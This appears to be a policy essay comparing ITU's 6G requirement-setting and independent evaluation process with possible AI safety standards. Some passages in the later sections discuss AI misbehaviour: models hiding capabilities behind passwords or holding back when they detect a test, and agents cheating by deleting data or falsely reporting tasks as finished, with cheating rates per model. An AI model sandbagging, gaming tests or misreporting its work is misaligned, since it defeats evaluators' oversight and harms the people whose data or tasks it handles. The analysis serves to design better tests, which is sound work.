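American policy on ITU and AI has reversed in four years. Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022) proposed an AI resolution to the Bucharest conference. Resolution 214 grew out of that proposal and a European one. Two years later, Australia, Canada and the United States (2024) asked for a companion resolution on ITU-T's AI standards, limited to those that support telecommunications. The three governments wanted ITU to do this work within its existing mandate.

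In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House complained that too many efforts by international bodies, including the ITU, favoured burdensome rules or were influenced by Chinese companies. In June 2026 Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg rejected a global governance framework for AI and proposed partnerships among free-market economies instead, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI, as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. The State Department has also ordered its diplomats at international organisations to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (2026).

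The new policy reached ITU in time for its Plenipotentiary Conference, where member states set the union's direction every four years. The 2026 conference ran in Doha from 9 to 27 November. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, an opinion piece by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, describes an American proposal that would have rewritten Resolution 214, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", deleting references to shared concerns and barring ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. Rutkowski calls the five other proposals on the resolution modest. They came from African, European and Arab groups of states, from Australia, and from China, India and Vietnam together. ITU's page for the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) dates the addendum to 25 October, about two weeks before the conference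 opened.

A ban worded like that would probably have covered safety evaluation standards, since regulators are among their obvious users. It might not have covered a standard for making AI agents work with phone networks.

The public account of the outcome suggests that the United States did not get everything it wanted. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the agreed priorities, which include secure and interoperable use of AI, support for international AI standards and help for developing countries that lack AI skills. The text still uses the ordinary term "AI". *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (Arete News, 2026) describes the result as an expansion of ITU's AI work. But the standards on Gibson's list are meant to make communication technologies more efficient and resilient, which is a narrow basis for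 testing whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon.

CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of ITU's 194 member states attended the conference and 158 signed its formal outcome, the Final Acts. ITU restricts access to the provisional text, so any changes to Resolution 214 are not yet public. Small differences in wording could determine whether ITU may develop safety evaluations or only discuss AI in networks.

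The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, wants to limit ITU for other reasons. Its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) opposes giving ITU more authority over internet governance, internet standards and network architecture, because existing multi-stakeholder bodies already do that work. This objection applies to AI safety standards only where ITU would duplicate the work of SC 42 or the safety institutes, which is a real possibility. The EU also asked ITU to avoid duplication and keep to its mandate. Within that mandate, the EU supported ITU's work with other UN agencies on using trustworthy AI for sustainable development.

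Civil society groups object to who takes part in AI governance. In July the UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. Stokel-Walker reports that it has no members from civil society or academia, and that an open letter protested against AI governance shaped only by states and companies. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed the letter, argues that organisations working with vulnerable people hear first about harm from AI.

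The commission does not write standards, so the complaint does not prove that ITU's technical groups exclude people. The Internet Society itself takes part in ITU-T as a non-state member. But the objection matters more for AI safety than it would for 6G. The operators who will buy 6G equipment take part alongside its makers, and they will notice if it performs badly. Many of the people whom a dangerous model could harm are not its customers, and a consensus among governments and developers could leave them out.

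ITU officials answer such criticism by arguing that few alternatives are possible. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of ITU's standardisation bureau, told the July summit that standards are the most practical starting point for cooperation on AI. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, said there that binding global frameworks are practically out of reach in the present political climate. Philippe Metzger, who heads IEC, argued that international standards give companies credibility and market access. These replies came before the American proposal and answer only part of it. They address the fear of a world regulator, since ITU cannot force anyone to adopt a standard, but not the American suspicion that China has too much influence over what ITU writes.

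### Whether American and Chinese developers would sit in one room

China has put more effort into ITU than its rivals have. Arnaud Taddei, a Broadcom strategist who chairs ITU's study group on security standards, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what ITU is, while the Chinese have planned and organised their participation. Chinese institutions lead the evaluation initiative and a new focus group on embodied AI, which covers robots and other machines that act in the physical world. China is also building organisations of its own. Its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). That same month, China sent the UN a position paper on governing cyberspace. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to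 UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, presents the position paper as a response to American use of AI as a weapon against other countries.

Chinese companies will join international work on safety when China hosts it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) calls for countries to coordinate their safety evaluations so that the results are comparable and open to review. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and the model developer MiniMax contributed to the report, as did the British Standards Institution and several Western researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not listed as contributors. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, includes American developers but no Chinese ones.

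Telecoms companies have kept attending standards meetings together through worse relations than these, but they needed a change in US export rules. After the United States put Huawei on its export blacklist in 2019, American engineers were unsure whether they could lawfully discuss technology with Huawei's staff at these meetings, and some companies held back. In 2020 the Commerce Department changed its rules to allow such discussions. The United States added the Chinese model developer Zhipu to the blacklist in January 2025. An AI committee with formal procedures could probably use the same exemption, but private talks between laboratories might not qualify.

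AI safety tests are also harder to discuss than 6G. Engineers can discuss how fast a 6G phone should download data without revealing anything dangerous, but a good test for cyber attacks or biological weapons contains realistic tasks and sometimes their solutions, which neither government would readily give the other. The two sides could more easily agree that a report should state which safeguards were off, how many attempts the model had, and how much computing it used. An agreed reporting format would have spared readers some of the confusion about Zero Energy, and it would reveal no attack methods.

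AI agents offer another opportunity, because they give developers a motive like the telecoms industry's. An agent that books travel or pays invoices has to deal with agents from other companies, and each needs to know whom the other acts for. A developer whose agents others refuse to recognise would lose business. China already has national standards for how agents identify themselves, so American companies that want a different approach have a reason to take part.

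SC 42 is a more likely place for such a meeting than ITU, since both countries already vote there and the American standards body runs the secretariat. It could agree on a shared format for test reports or agent identity. Agreement on which capabilities are too dangerous to release is much less likely, because each government would be limiting its own companies without being sure that the other would do the same.

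## What a performance requirement is and whether AI safety can have one

If governments agreed on which AI capabilities were too dangerous, they would still have to define the limit in a way that testers could check. ITU-R has turned broad aims into checkable minimums for several generations of mobile technology. But most of its requirements specify how much a technology must be able to do, and much of AI safety is about preventing a model from doing certain things.

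### From a research target to a requirement

ITU-R's framework for 6G, Recommendation M.2160, gives researchers ranges to aim for. ITU's chart includes a delay of 0.1 to 1 millisecond, 1 million to 100 million connected devices per square kilometre, and positioning accurate to 1 to 10 centimetres. ISPreview's *ITU sets framework for future 6G mobile broadband standard* (2023) quotes examples of 50, 100 and 200 gigabits per second for the peak data rate, which is the most that one device could receive under ideal conditions. *Will there be a 7G?* (2026) puts the target for spectral efficiency, the amount of data a network carries per unit of radio spectrum, at roughly 1.5 to 3 times that of 5G. In a working text, ITU (2024) warned that a technology might not reach all these values at once.

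The minimums that followed are much easier to meet than the research targets. According to *Operator-Controlled 6G* (2026), ITU-R requires a peak rate of 36 Gbit/s, which is below the lowest research example. It requires positioning to within 75 centimetres indoors, more than seven times coarser than the loosest research value. Delay, reliability and device density stayed at the easy end of their ranges, where 5G already was. Companies that expect to submit a candidate have a reason to keep the minimums easy to meet, because a candidate can fail for missing a minimum but loses nothing by missing a research target.

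The peak data rate illustrates how companies settle on a number. 3GPP debated its own target in Baltimore in December 2025, and its *Moderator's summary on 6GR peak data rate* (2025) records the proposals. A group of mostly network operators, including Deutsche Telekom, AT&T and BT, wanted to keep 5G's target of 20 Gbit/s. They pointed out that the typical peak on today's networks is about 2 Gbit/s, a tenth of that target. Samsung proposed 24 as a compromise, MediaTek 40, Qualcomm 80 and ZTE 100. SK Telecom preferred either no number or one labelled "theoretical", and the final ITU-R list uses the term "theoretical peak data rate".

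The moderator, from the Japanese operator NTT DOCOMO, suggested 24 to 48 Gbit/s over 400 to 800 megahertz (MHz) of spectrum. An alternative proposal in the same document was 36 Gbit/s over 600 MHz, the midpoints of the two ranges. Ngo and colleagues report that 3GPP approved the midpoint values in June 2026.

Setting a 6G requirement midway between companies' proposals does no harm, because a network slightly slower than ZTE wanted endangers nobody. A limit on a dangerous AI capability would have to be based on evidence about harm, because the midpoint between two developers' preferred limits could be well above the level at which harm begins.

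### The 20 requirements and their values

ITU counts seven of the 20 requirements as new, while Lee counts six. The difference may come from subtracting different numbers of 5G requirements from 20. ITU's *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2020 radio interface(s)* (2017), the draft of the matching 5G Report, has 13 because it treats two kinds of delay as one requirement, whereas Lee lists them separately, which would make 14.

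ITU has not published the 6G values, so the table draws on other sources. "ITU-R" marks values that *Operator-Controlled 6G* or Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), in *6G*, attribute to ITU-R. Both papers develop the same business proposal for network operators, so they are not independent sources. "3GPP" marks 3GPP's own targets. "Proposed" marks ranges from 6G-IA's *Contribution to ITU-R Working Party 5D Liaison Statement to External Organizations* (2025). Two manufacturers and three operators submitted that document on behalf of the European industry association eight months before Working Party 5D agreed the final values. Where two values appear, the first is for downloads and the second for uploads. Data rates and efficiencies with only one value are for downloads.

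| Requirement | 5G minimum | 6G figure | Origin of the 6G figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak data rate | 20 / 10 Gbit/s | 36 / 18 Gbit/s | ITU-R, 3GPP |
| Data rate that 95% of users reach, dense city | 100 Mbit/s | 125–500 Mbit/s | Proposed |
| Peak spectral efficiency | 30 / 15 bit/s per hertz | 60 / 30 bit/s per hertz | 3GPP |
| Average spectral efficiency, dense city | 7.8 bit/s per hertz | 23.4 bit/s per hertz | 3GPP |
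| Spectral efficiency that 95% of users reach, dense city | 0.225 bit/s per hertz | 0.337–0.675 bit/s per hertz | Proposed |
| Traffic capacity of an area, indoors | 10 Mbit/s per m² | 10–50 Mbit/s per m² | Proposed |
| Connection density | 1 million devices per km² | 1 million devices per km² | ITU-R |
| Mobility (top speed of the user, countryside) | 500 km/h | 120–500 km/h | Proposed |
| Interruption when changing base station | 0 ms | 0 ms | Proposed |
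| Delay in delivering data, most demanding uses | 1 ms | 1 ms | ITU-R |
| Delay in waking from an idle state | 20 ms | 10–20 ms | Proposed |
| Reliability | 99.999% | 99.999% | ITU-R |
| Bandwidth | At least 100 MHz | At least 400 MHz | ITU-R |
| Energy efficiency | No number | Not public | |
| Composite requirement (several properties at once) | None | Not public | |
| Positioning of connected devices | None | 0.75 m indoors, 6 m in a city | ITU-R |
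| Sensing of unconnected objects | None | 95% detection, 5% false alarms | ITU-R, 3GPP |
| AI-related requirement | None | Not public | |
| Resilience and extended connectivity | None | Not public | |
| Link distance | None | Proponent reports it in the application | |

ITU-R can also write a requirement without a number. For energy efficiency, 5G had to let network equipment and phones sleep for long periods when they had no data to send. Evaluators could check this by reading the design.

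### Two worked examples

The peak rate is bandwidth multiplied by spectral efficiency. Dividing 36 Gbit/s by 600 MHz gives a spectral efficiency of 60 bits per second for each hertz of spectrum. In the Baltimore document, Samsung assumes that each symbol carries 10 bits, the antennas send eight streams at once, and overhead takes up a quarter of the capacity, which gives the same figure (10 × 8 × 0.75 = 60).

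The same division for 5G, 20 Gbit/s divided by 30 bits per second per hertz, gives 667 MHz, so the 6G requirement implies slightly less spectrum than the 5G one did. ZTE had objected in Baltimore that any target below 40 Gbit/s could give the impression that mobile networks were losing spectrum. The minimums are also lower than what the technology can achieve. In 3GPP's own evaluation, 5G reached 46 to 49 bits per second per hertz when it used separate channels for sending and receiving, compared with the required 30.

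A reliability requirement must specify precise test conditions as well as a probability. The 5G requirement is that a candidate technology deliver a 32-byte packet within 1 millisecond, with a probability of 99.999%, over a link as poor as one at the edge of a city base station's coverage. Changing the packet size or the link quality would change the requirement.

Suppose an evaluator sends *n* packets and none fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the evaluator needs this chance to be 5% or less, so *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). For 99.999% reliability, *p* is 0.00001 and *n* must be at least 299,572. Dividing 3 by *p* gives a quick approximation, in this case 300,000. If one packet fails, the evaluator needs to send about 474,000 packets to support the same claim.

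A computer can simulate 300,000 packets. The industry shares channel models, which describe mathematically how signals weaken and reflect in a given kind of place. Each simulated packet can be a fresh draw from an agreed distribution, so everyone knows which conditions the trials represent. AI testers have no agreed model of the situations an AI system will face.

### Floors and ceilings

A floor is a minimum level of performance that a technology must reach. Most of the 20 requirements are floors, including the one on delay, where a smaller number means better performance. A ceiling is a limit on what a technology can do, such as "the model must not be able to break into a guarded network".

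The 6G requirement for sensing limits both missed detections and false alarms. Lin (2026), in *Integrated Sensing and Communication in 3GPP*, gives 3GPP's targets: the network must detect objects such as drones or people with 95% probability and have a false alarm probability of at most 5%. Without the false alarm limit, a detector that reported a drone everywhere would pass. Lin notes that a more sensitive setting detects objects that return weaker signals but also produces more reports to check. Together, the two limits can separate good designs from bad ones. For example, Ngo and colleagues report that in 3GPP's study of drone detection with 5G, networks with several transmission points met both limits and those with a single point did not.

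The filters that stop AI models from helping with attacks involve the same trade-off. A filter that blocks every request would stop all the harmful ones but make the model useless, so a requirement would need to set both a minimum share of harmful requests to block and a maximum share of harmless requests that can be blocked. The tester would have to measure both on the same version of the model with the same settings, much as the composite requirement for 6G covers several properties together. Otherwise a developer could use a strict version for the safety test and sell a lenient one.

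Ceilings on dangerous capabilities are harder to test. One success proves that a model is over the limit, but a model over the limit may still fail repeatedly because the tester gave poor instructions, stopped after too few attempts or used the wrong tools, or because the model detected the test and held back. The incentives also differ, since a 6G proponent wants its candidate to perform as well as possible in the test, while an AI developer under a ceiling benefits from a weak test.

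*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the gap between measured and actual ability can be. The researchers trained language models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Without it the models seemed incapable, but further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability. Because the researchers hid the ability on purpose, the experiment shows that such a gap is possible but not that it is common in ordinary models.

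A small number of attempts also leaves a model's true success rate uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, the AISI cyber range. If another model failed all 12, its true success rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. An attacker with that success rate would need about five attempts on average to succeed.

A standard could address this by requiring testers to switch off the safeguards, make a minimum number of attempts and spend a minimum amount on computing. A tester could then report that a model did not break in during 500 attempts at $50 each. That result would be useful, though a government with a larger budget might still get the model to break in.

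### A cheating rate as a requirement

A limit on how often a model misbehaves is easier to test than a limit on what it can do, because a rate is measured over a stated set of situations. Gray Swan's cheating rates from December 2026 could be used for such a limit. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

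The measure separates the models clearly, which makes the pass mark contentious. A limit of 10% would pass the first three, while a limit of 1% would pass only OpenAI's model, so Google and Anthropic would have more than a technical interest in the choice.

Suppose a standard required a cheating rate below 0.1%. By the formula used for radio packets, a model would need 2,995 runs without cheating to pass. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy cost an estimated $50. At that price, the test would cost about $150,000, which a large developer can easily afford. At its present rate, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 24 times in that many runs.

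However, a rule that allows no failures would be too strict. A model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 clean runs. A model would need a rate of about 0.0035% to pass nine times out of ten. Allowing one cheat in about 4,740 runs would support the same claim and fail fewer good models. Even a model that met the limit could do damage at scale, because agents that carried out a million tasks a day at a rate of 0.1% would cheat 1,000 times a day.

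The choice of scenarios matters more than the number of runs. An average cheating rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that an agent cheats occasionally in all of them, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one and never in the other 24. If a tester spread 2,995 runs evenly over the 25 scenarios, each would get about 120. Finding no cheating in 120 runs shows only that the rate in that scenario is below about 2.5%. Showing a rate below 0.1% in every scenario would take almost 75,000 runs.

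Testers would also learn little about a 26th scenario from extra runs of the same 25. Suppose a tester picked 25 situations at random from everything an agent might face, and the agent behaved well in all of them, however often the tester repeated them. At 95% confidence, the agent could still misbehave in up to 11% of other situations. For a claim about agents' work in general, one run in each of 2,995 different situations would be far better evidence than thousands of repetitions of the same 25.

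A tester could draw those situations from records of real use to measure how often an ordinary customer would encounter cheating. But real use is mostly routine work, where cheating wastes a few hours of someone's time. The tester could instead concentrate on tasks where cheating could do serious harm, such as those where an agent can delete other people's files, approve payments or check the safety of another system. The second approach is better for a safety standard, and 5G provides a precedent. ITU-R tested reliability at the edge of coverage, where the link is worst, and set a data rate that 95% of users must reach, rather than an average rate. An AI standard could likewise limit the cheating rate in the worst 5% of scenarios.

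Testing each situation only once, however, would miss inconsistency. Suppose two models each answer 97% of a set of questions correctly on a single try. One always misses the same 3%, while the other fails at random on 3% of tries. If a question counts as correct only when the model gets it right five times in a row, the first model still scores 97% but the second drops to 86%. The first is easier to manage under a safety requirement because a tester can find the questions it gets wrong, and the developer can then fix those failures or forbid those uses. A standard would therefore have to specify the number of repetitions as well as the number of situations.

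### Properties that companies did not want to measure

Security is the 6G property that most resembles AI safety, because both depend on what a determined attacker can find. In December 2024, security, resilience and interoperability were candidates for the list of requirements. 3GPP's *Moderator's summary for discussion on IMT-2030 TPRs* (2024) records that Samsung and Huawei opposed including them as numerical requirements because it was not obvious how to define them. Nokia thought interoperability was hard to define numerically, while NTT DOCOMO supported the wording then under discussion in ITU-R.

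Six months later, the European industry group 6G-IA took a similar view. It wrote "Target values are not applicable" for all three properties and suggested that evaluators inspect the design or that proponents describe it in their applications.

The final list includes resilience, combined with extended connectivity, but leaves out security and interoperability. According to IEEE ComSoc Techblog, the October 2026 submission Report encourages proponents to describe how their technology incorporates security and resilience, along with other design principles. A 6G candidate can therefore pass without meeting a specific security requirement. The list's drafters had decades of experience with measurable requirements and still left out security, the one property that depends on an opponent. This omission is the strongest evidence from 6G against the premise that safety can be written as measurable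 requirements.

Most companies in the 2024 discussion supported an AI-related requirement. Proposed measures included the delay, accuracy and energy use of AI functions. Samsung, Nokia, MediaTek and the Chinese equipment maker CATT did not want numerical targets. Nokia argued that AI that helps run the network did not need a separate requirement, and that the existing reliability requirement could cover a network that serves AI applications.

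The working party set up a separate drafting group for AI in February 2025 and another in October, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *ITU-R WP 5D reports on* the new requirements. The resulting requirement is an optional one among the 20 performance requirements, and it concerns how well a network supports AI, not whether the AI is safe.

### Standardising the handling of AI models

3GPP decided to standardise how AI models are handled, but not the models themselves. This causes the most difficulty when a model is split between the phone and the network. The half in the phone compresses a report on signal quality, and the half in the network reconstructs it. If Samsung makes the phone and Ericsson makes the network, the two halves have to work together even though neither company has seen the other's model.

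Common rules for handling the models do not guarantee that a model's two halves will work together, so 3GPP is running trials in which companies train the halves across different equipment. Ngo and colleagues call the approach a gamble that has not yet succeeded. They also find that companies tend to keep the techniques they can test across manufacturers and drop the others.

AI safety standards could use the same division. A standard could require a developer to record which version of a model is in use, monitor it after release, log what agents do and let an operator stop an agent mid-task. An evaluator could check most of this by inspection, without needing agreement on what the model can do. But the weakness would be greater than in 3GPP's case. Engineers notice when two halves of a network model do not work together, because calls and downloads suffer, but an AI model can go through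 a well-run process with complete records and still be dangerous.

### Radio exposure limits, a safety ceiling that works

Mobile phones do have to meet a safety limit on how much radio energy the body may absorb. It is not one of the 20 requirements, and ITU-R does not set it. Many countries follow the guidelines of the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), an independent scientific body, while the United States uses limits set by its Federal Communications Commission. ITU publishes guidance on how to measure exposure and check it against such limits.

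ICNIRP started from the amount of heating that could harm tissue. For the head and torso, it put the threshold at 20 watts absorbed per kilogram, averaged over 10 grams of tissue. It then divided by ten to set the limit for the general public, 2 watts per kilogram. To test a phone, a laboratory makes it transmit at full power beside a liquid-filled model of a head and measures how much energy the liquid absorbs.

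Regulators enforce the limits. In 2023, the French spectrum agency ANFR tested an iPhone 12 as it would be held in the hand or carried in a pocket and measured 5.74 watts per kilogram, above the European limit of 4 for that test. France halted sales until Apple changed the software.

The ceiling works because scientists can estimate the dose at which harm begins and because the laboratory can produce the worst case, which is full power. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, there is no agreed scale of assistance with a known threshold of harm, and no setting reveals everything the model can do. Switching off the safeguards comes closest, but it removes only one obstacle to measuring the model's full capability.

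The division of labour would be easier to copy. Phone makers help write the test methods but do not set the limits on public exposure. AI developers could likewise help design the tests while governments, with independent scientific advice, set the limits. Developers then could not bargain over a safety limit as companies do over a peak data rate.

ITU-R does work on another kind of ceiling, the limits on stray signals that could interfere with other radio users. This work has gone more slowly than the work on floors. Study Group 5 approved the 5G performance requirements in 2017. In December 2024 it sent draft Recommendations on unwanted emissions from 5G equipment back to Working Party 5D, which then discussed whether to turn them into Reports, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. Exceeding these limits would disturb other spectrum users' services, so those users have a strong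 interest in the exact wording.

### AI requirements that a standards body could write now

A standards body could already write a requirement for how AI agents behave, with the same parts as the 5G reliability requirement. It might apply to agents that can change other people's files. The standard would have to define cheating precisely enough for two testers to classify the same run the same way. For instance, it could define cheating as deleting or altering data without permission, or falsely reporting a task as finished. The tester would draw 299 different situations from published categories, keep the individual tasks secret, and give the agent the tools it would have in normal use. If the agent completed all 299 without cheating, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that the agent cheats in fewer than 1% of such situations.

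GPT-6.2 Astra would probably fail, since it would have about a 9% chance of 299 clean runs if its 0.8% rate held in these situations. Companies in a consensus process rarely agree to a test that all their products would fail, so a first version would probably have a looser limit. In 3GPP, Apple asked the group to give low priority to reliability beyond 99.999%, the level 5G already had to meet. *Operator-Controlled 6G* gives the same value for 6G. A loose limit would still exclude the worst models. At a limit of 10%, a model would need only 29 clean runs to pass, and one that cheated in half of its runs would have almost no chance of doing so.

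Filters could have a pair of requirements like those for sensing. An attacker would look for requests that get through, so the test would have to include people trying to defeat the filter as well as a fixed list of prompts. Controls such as logs and a working stop button could be yes-or-no requirements, as energy efficiency was for 5G. All of these requirements would need revising as models outgrew the tests.

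Dangerous capabilities need a different kind of rule, because testers can prove that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. A standard could, for example, require a developer to apply specified safeguards before release if its model broke into a specified cyber range even once. Several developers' own safety frameworks already work roughly this way. A model that did not break in would not be certified as safe, but its developer would not have to add those safeguards yet. GPT-6.2 Astra would clearly have triggered this rule on Zero Energy, since it broke in on all 12 attempts.

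## What independent evaluation is and who can carry it out

A rule that requires extra safeguards after a break-in works only if someone other than the developer can run the test and the developer's rivals accept the result. ITU-R faces the same problem with every mobile generation and relies on independent evaluation groups to check the proponents' own results. ITU has published many of the records from 5G, including those on two candidates on which the evaluators disagreed.

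### Testing a design that nobody has built

Evaluators usually judge a mobile technology before products exist, so they work from documents. ITU-R's guidelines give them three methods. Inspection means reading the design to see whether it includes a function, such as support for a given bandwidth. Analysis means calculating a value from the design, such as the peak data rate. Evaluators use simulation for properties that depend on chance or on many users at once, such as reliability. 5G India Forum's *Final Evaluation Report for DECT-2020 NR under Option-2 of IMT-2020 evaluation process* (2021) lists 16 properties that 5G evaluators checked, four by inspection, seven by analysis and five by simulation.

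The same report contains a good example of analysis. DECT-2020 is a radio technology for sensors and machines that grew out of cordless phones. The Indian group calculated its delay by adding up the processing time at both ends, the wait for the next transmission slot, the transmission itself and an allowance for repeat transmissions, a sum that anyone with the design documents can check. The total was 0.69 milliseconds with half-length slots, within the limit of 1 millisecond, and 1.23 milliseconds with full-length slots. The proponent had reported 0.79 milliseconds for full-length slots, which the group concluded was not possible.

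A simulation needs more conditions agreed beforehand. In one version of the 5G test for dense networks of sensors, base stations stand 500 metres apart, their antennas are 25 metres high and 80% of the devices are indoors. Each device sends a 32-byte message at random times, once every two hours on average. The candidate passes if it can serve a million devices per square kilometre and deliver at least 99% of messages within 10 seconds. ITU-R wrote conditions like these for five test environments in 5G and has seven for 6G.

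Evaluators can still get different answers for the same design. The Indian group calculated that a DECT-2020 device takes 15.66 milliseconds to wake from an idle state. ITU-R's *Evaluation by Wireless World Research Forum IEG of IMT-2020 candidate technology submissions* (2021) records 6.25 milliseconds from another group. Most of the gap is probably because the Indian group included the longest possible wait for a chance to transmit, 9.58 milliseconds. Without it, the total would have been about 6.1 milliseconds. Both figures were under the limit of 20 milliseconds, but with a limit of 10, the groups would have disagreed on whether the technology passed.

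### Who the evaluators are

ITU-R lists 14 evaluation groups for 5G, from industry associations, standards bodies and universities. Many have a commercial interest in the outcome. The association of India's mobile operators set up the 5G India Forum, whose evaluation group includes operators, manufacturers, universities and individual experts. Four of 3GPP's seven partners (ATIS in the United States, ETSI in Europe, TTA in South Korea and ARIB in Japan) have run evaluation groups under their own names, so organisations behind the main candidate have also judged its competitors.

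ETSI's committee for cordless phones submitted DECT-2020 together with the DECT Forum, an industry association, and ETSI's evaluation group then assessed the technology. The group published the result as ETSI's *Final Evaluation Report on DECT-2020 NR* (2021). The committee and the evaluation group may have worked quite separately, but a competitor would have reason to ask whether they did.

ITU's process documents mention no payment to evaluators, so the groups' members and public funds seem to cover the cost. The technical contacts for the Wireless World Research Forum, an association of companies and academics, work at the University of Piraeus and a small Greek technology company. The Canadian group's university partner had powerful servers but still had to queue for time on Compute Canada, the national research computing service.

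ITU-R relies on having many evaluators and an open process more than on strict independence. In February 2020 it received 27 reports from 12 groups. ITU published the results, and evaluators could question proponents and each other in a shared discussion area. A biased group can still submit a favourable report, but others can check its assumptions.

### The two 5G candidates that divided the evaluators

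ETSI and the DECT Forum submitted a set of two radio interfaces. It used 3GPP's 5G radio for fast broadband and DECT-2020 for dense sensor networks and for links that need high reliability and little delay. Nufront, a Chinese company, submitted a single interface called EUHT, which is closer to a wireless local network than to a mobile one. For 5G, a candidate had to meet the requirements in all five test environments, and each interface in a set had to meet them in at least two.

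In July 2019 Working Party 5D found that the self-evaluations from both candidates and from TSDSI, an Indian standards body, were incomplete. It gave all three until 10 September to supply what was missing and called this a one-time exception. All three met the deadline.

ITU-R's *Agreed ‘Way Forward’ Option 2* (2020) shows that most evaluators of DECT-2020 and EUHT found failures, although the usual account is that the two technologies lacked a complete evaluation that year. Four groups assessed DECT-2020, and three of them concluded that it missed the requirements for reliable links with little delay. The fourth thought it met those requirements but could not decide whether it met the ones for sensors. Eight groups assessed EUHT. Six reported failures, one reached no conclusion and one passed it in every environment.

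The working party's chair argued that the rules required ITU-R to "have no doubt" that a technology met the requirements, and that these two did not qualify. Five other submissions went ahead, two from 3GPP and one each from China, South Korea and TSDSI. The Chinese and Korean submissions were technically identical to 3GPP material, so the evaluators had far less variety to deal with than if all five had been different.

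The chair offered the remaining candidates two options. They could start again in the next general revision, which might take until 2023 or 2024, or return to the evaluation step and finish in 2021. Some governments preferred starting again but accepted the faster option as a compromise. The working party again called this a one-time exception that set no precedent. It fixed the specifications at the versions it had received by that summer, so that neither proponent could redesign its technology during the second evaluation.

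The evaluators found that ITU-R's guidelines did not fit the candidates. In DECT-2020, devices relay one another's messages to a base station. The guidelines assumed that every device connects directly to a base station, and they had no channel model for a link between two devices near the ground. The 5G India Forum, whose results ITU filed as document IMT-2020/65, found no suitable model in the proponent's specifications either, so it used a 3GPP model for city streets that the proponent suggested.

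A proponent that helps choose the test conditions could choose favourable ones. That risk was limited here because the model for links between devices came from 3GPP, whose technology competes with DECT-2020. The Canadian Evaluation Group's *CEG Report on the re-evaluation* (2021) also takes its model from the same 3GPP document. The Indian group let 1% of devices relay messages, while the Canadian set-up in May 2021 let all of them do so. Both groups found that DECT-2020 could serve a million devices per square kilometre, so that result does not seem to depend on a favourable assumption about relaying.

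Time was also short in the second round of evaluation. One simulation run for a single base station site could take the Canadian group days, and the full layout had 19 sites. The group finished after finding ways to speed up the computation, and ITU-R's *Evaluation by the Canadian Evaluation Group (CEG) of IMT-2020 candidate technology submissions* (2021) reports a loss of 0.214% of messages. For EUHT, the group ran out of time and marked all five environments "unable to evaluate". The Indian group had found in the first round that DECT-2020 failed on reliability. In the second round it had new information but no time to repeat the test, so the earlier finding became an open question.

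Some disputes lasted until just before the deciding meeting in October 2021. According to ITU-R's document list, the Japanese group still questioned how many devices DECT-2020 could serve. The Japanese and Indian groups were also still questioning EUHT results that appear to have depended on combining several radio channels.

ITU-R's *The outcome of ‘Way Forward’ Option 2* (2022) reports that, in the final tally, three groups found that DECT-2020 met the requirements for both sensors and reliable links with little delay. Two others confirmed this for sensors but could not reach a conclusion on the links, and one gave no conclusion on either. Working Party 5D accepted the technology. Study Group 5 adopted it as part of the 5G standards in February 2022, according to DECT Forum's *ITU-R Approves DECT-2020 as New 5G Technology Standard* (2022).

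Nufront withdrew EUHT at the October 2021 meeting, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *ETSI DECT-2020 approved* (2021). Nufront submitted new versions in 2022 and 2024, but both failed. ITU-R's *The outcome for the “Nufront Proponent”* (2022) reports that three groups found failures, while a research centre in Beijing found that the technology passed in all five environments. ITU-R's *The outcome for the “Nufront Proponent”* (2025) reports that all three participating groups found failures.

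| Decision | Candidate | What the evaluators found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | DECT-2020 | 3 failures, 1 partial pass | Back to evaluation |
| July 2020 | EUHT | 6 failures, 1 without a conclusion, 1 pass | Back to evaluation |
| October 2021 | DECT-2020 | 3 passes, 2 partial passes, 1 without a conclusion | Acceptance |
| October 2021 | EUHT | Some disputes still open | Withdrawal |
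| October 2022 | EUHT, new version | 3 failures, 1 pass | Refusal |
| February 2025 | EUHT, newer version | 3 failures | Refusal |

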